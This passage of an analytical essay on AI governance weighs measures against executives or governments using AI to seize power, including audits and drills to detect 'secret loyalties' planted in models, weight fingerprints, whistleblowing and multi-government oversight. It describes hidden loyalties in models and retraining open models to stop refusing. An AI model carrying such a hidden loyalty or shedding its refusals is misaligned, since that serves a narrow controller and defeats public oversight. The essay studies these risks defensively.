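Forethought recommends measures that would make it hard for an executive to act alone. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, more than one person would review every change to the code, and using a model without safeguards would require permission from several people. A company could also take a fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from its weights that almost certainly changes if anyone alters them. If several outsiders kept copies, nobody could secretly tamper with the model later. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty already present when the model was finished.

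To find that kind of loyalty, auditors need the code, its change history and, as the experiment with a hidden objective suggested, the training data. Forethought also suggests realistic drills in which a team tries to insert a loyalty into one of the company's models. A regulator would learn from the results how often the other safeguards work, which no existing law requires a company to find out.

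A strong, independent board could insist on these measures, but OpenAI's and Nvidia's boards could not enforce their decisions about a chief executive. Boards would probably have more success requiring two signatures on a training change than dismissing a popular leader, because staff and investors have little reason to threaten to leave over a signature requirement.

Whistleblowers can expose a decision that no auditor has looked for. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), people who work with or for a developer have been able since August 2026 to report to the AI Office through a secure inbox and remain anonymous while answering its questions. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against whistleblowers, but the earlier text of its bill protects only employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who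 noticed a strange instruction in the training data might have no protection.

If AI replaces most of the staff, fewer people will be there to notice wrongdoing. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. That might replace some of the lost whistleblowers, but false alarms could be common, and users would have to accept software that sometimes reports them. The developer would decide whether to train the model to do this.

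The same weakness affects the rules that developers publish for their models. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Because the rule is public, staff, users and researchers can compare the model's behaviour with it and object if the company weakens it. But the constitution is written for models offered to the general public, and some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully follow it. Anthropic also writes the rule and trains the models itself. Forethought suggests putting such rules into laws and government contracts, which one executive can't change alone.

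### The danger of strengthening governments

Overseeing a company usually gives more power to a government, which already has an army, police and prisons. If the aim is to stop one person from controlling society, it seems perverse to give more power over AI to the people already closest to doing so.

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering an order that would require government clearance before a company released certain frontier models. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the same order might also have restricted companies' efforts to stop the government from using their models. Such a restriction would have made it much harder for Anthropic to maintain its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

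Officials could easily abuse a power to approve models without being noticed. Suppose every new model needs a licence, and a three-month delay costs its developer $5 billion. Officials who wanted the company's assistant to be kinder to the president could delay the application without ordering any change, and the company's managers would work out for themselves what might help. The administration has already shown an interest in the content of models' outputs. An executive order of December 2025 told officials to look for state laws that distort "truthful outputs", which would require somebody in government to decide what is truthful.

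A government could also take over AI development altogether. Forethought warns that a single national project would leave no comparable rival to test its models for secret loyalties. The project would have to audit itself, perhaps with AI systems that had the same hidden loyalty. Without competitors for customers, it would also have less reason to share its best capabilities. Whoever controlled the project would have exclusive access to those capabilities, which makes a coup easier, and legal authority that a company lacks.

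The objection is weak because leaving companies alone doesn't keep AI out of a government's hands. The Defense Department used its existing powers against Anthropic, and Trump influenced Nvidia's board, both without an AI safety law. A president who wants obedient robots can buy them from any willing supplier, whether or not a regulator audits that supplier. Without oversight, the public would have no protection against the companies and little more protection against the government than it would have with oversight.

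Governments' powers over AI also differ in how dangerous they are. Officials who can read a company's training records might leak its secrets or harass it, but they could not use that access alone to build a loyal army. Officials who can block a model's release could demand favours in return for approval. The most dangerous power is to order a company to train a model as the government wishes or to hand over its models. Oversight, as defined earlier, doesn't include giving overseers their own models.

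Amodei prefers joint oversight by several elected governments, which he says would take years to set up. *Obsolete* counters that he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If he is right about both, he and his rivals would still be in charge when that AI arrived, so the delay suits him.

Whether five governments are safer than one depends on what each can do alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 10% chance of being led by someone who would abuse AI. If any one of them could take over a developer's models, the chance that at least one such leader could do so would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single government. If all five had to agree, the chance that all five leaders were abusers would be 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Real governments are not independent, because the same political movements can spread through several countries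 at once. Even so, each government can safely have a right to inspect, but taking control of a model should need very wide agreement.

Forethought would apply the same principle within a country, so that no one person could direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. Important orders would need approval from several senior officials, and possibly judges. The army would buy AI from several independent suppliers. Legislators from all major parties would learn what the strongest models can do and who is using them. Contracts would let either the company or the government veto especially dangerous projects.

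Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It argues that he could not remove all of them alone, and might never consider a coup if he saw no opportunity for one. This seems right for a leader who faces an independent legislature, but one whose party controls the legislature and obeys him could probably remove most of the protections.

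The objection is a good reason not to let one president license models at his discretion or run the leading project. It is a much weaker reason to reject inspections, especially if courts and opposition legislators can also inspect the government's own use of AI. The Illinois text gets this wrong because it puts duties on companies but excludes lawful federal activity.

### Spreading AI more widely or not building it

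A society could try to spread AI power among many people instead of overseeing the few who hold it. Open models help with this, and outsiders can search their weights for hidden loyalties. But anyone with a copy can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so a rule built into the model against helping with coups would bind only users who chose to keep it.

Forethought therefore proposes sharing some capabilities more widely than others. Most people would get access to strategic advice, so that no leader has much better advice than his opponents. People who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first. Employees and auditors would have access to the AI that does AI research, so that an executive could not use it to create loyalties they could not detect. The public would not get military capabilities, which several government bodies would oversee. The restricted access to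 Mythos partly fits this scheme, but a company chose which defenders received it.

Competition authorities could break up dominant firms or stop them from merging. The domination and public-function grounds both support this, since customers with real alternatives depend less on any one supplier. Forethought favours keeping chips, data centres and models in separate companies, which would stop a firm such as Google from competing with Anthropic while also renting it computing power. Antitrust would still leave a controller at the head of each company, and it would do nothing about a head of state with an obedient army. It could also lead to more accidents by increasing the number of developers.

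Obsolete calls for the public to decide whether anyone should build such systems at all, and suggests that a citizens' assembly or a referendum could also decide whether to let AI improve itself. On democratic grounds, this is the most direct remedy available, because audits and safety plans are based on the assumption that the systems will be built. A ban that everyone obeyed would also remove most of the threat, though people would lose any benefits the banned systems would have produced.

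Enforcing a ban would take a good deal of oversight. Inspectors would have to know who owned large numbers of AI chips and what they were running on them, in every country able to build the banned systems. Their job would be easier than an auditor's in one respect, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a few altered examples in a model's training data. But governments would be tempted to exempt their own laboratories. For anyone worried about coups, a ban with that exemption could be worse than no ban, because it would leave only heads of state with the most powerful AI.
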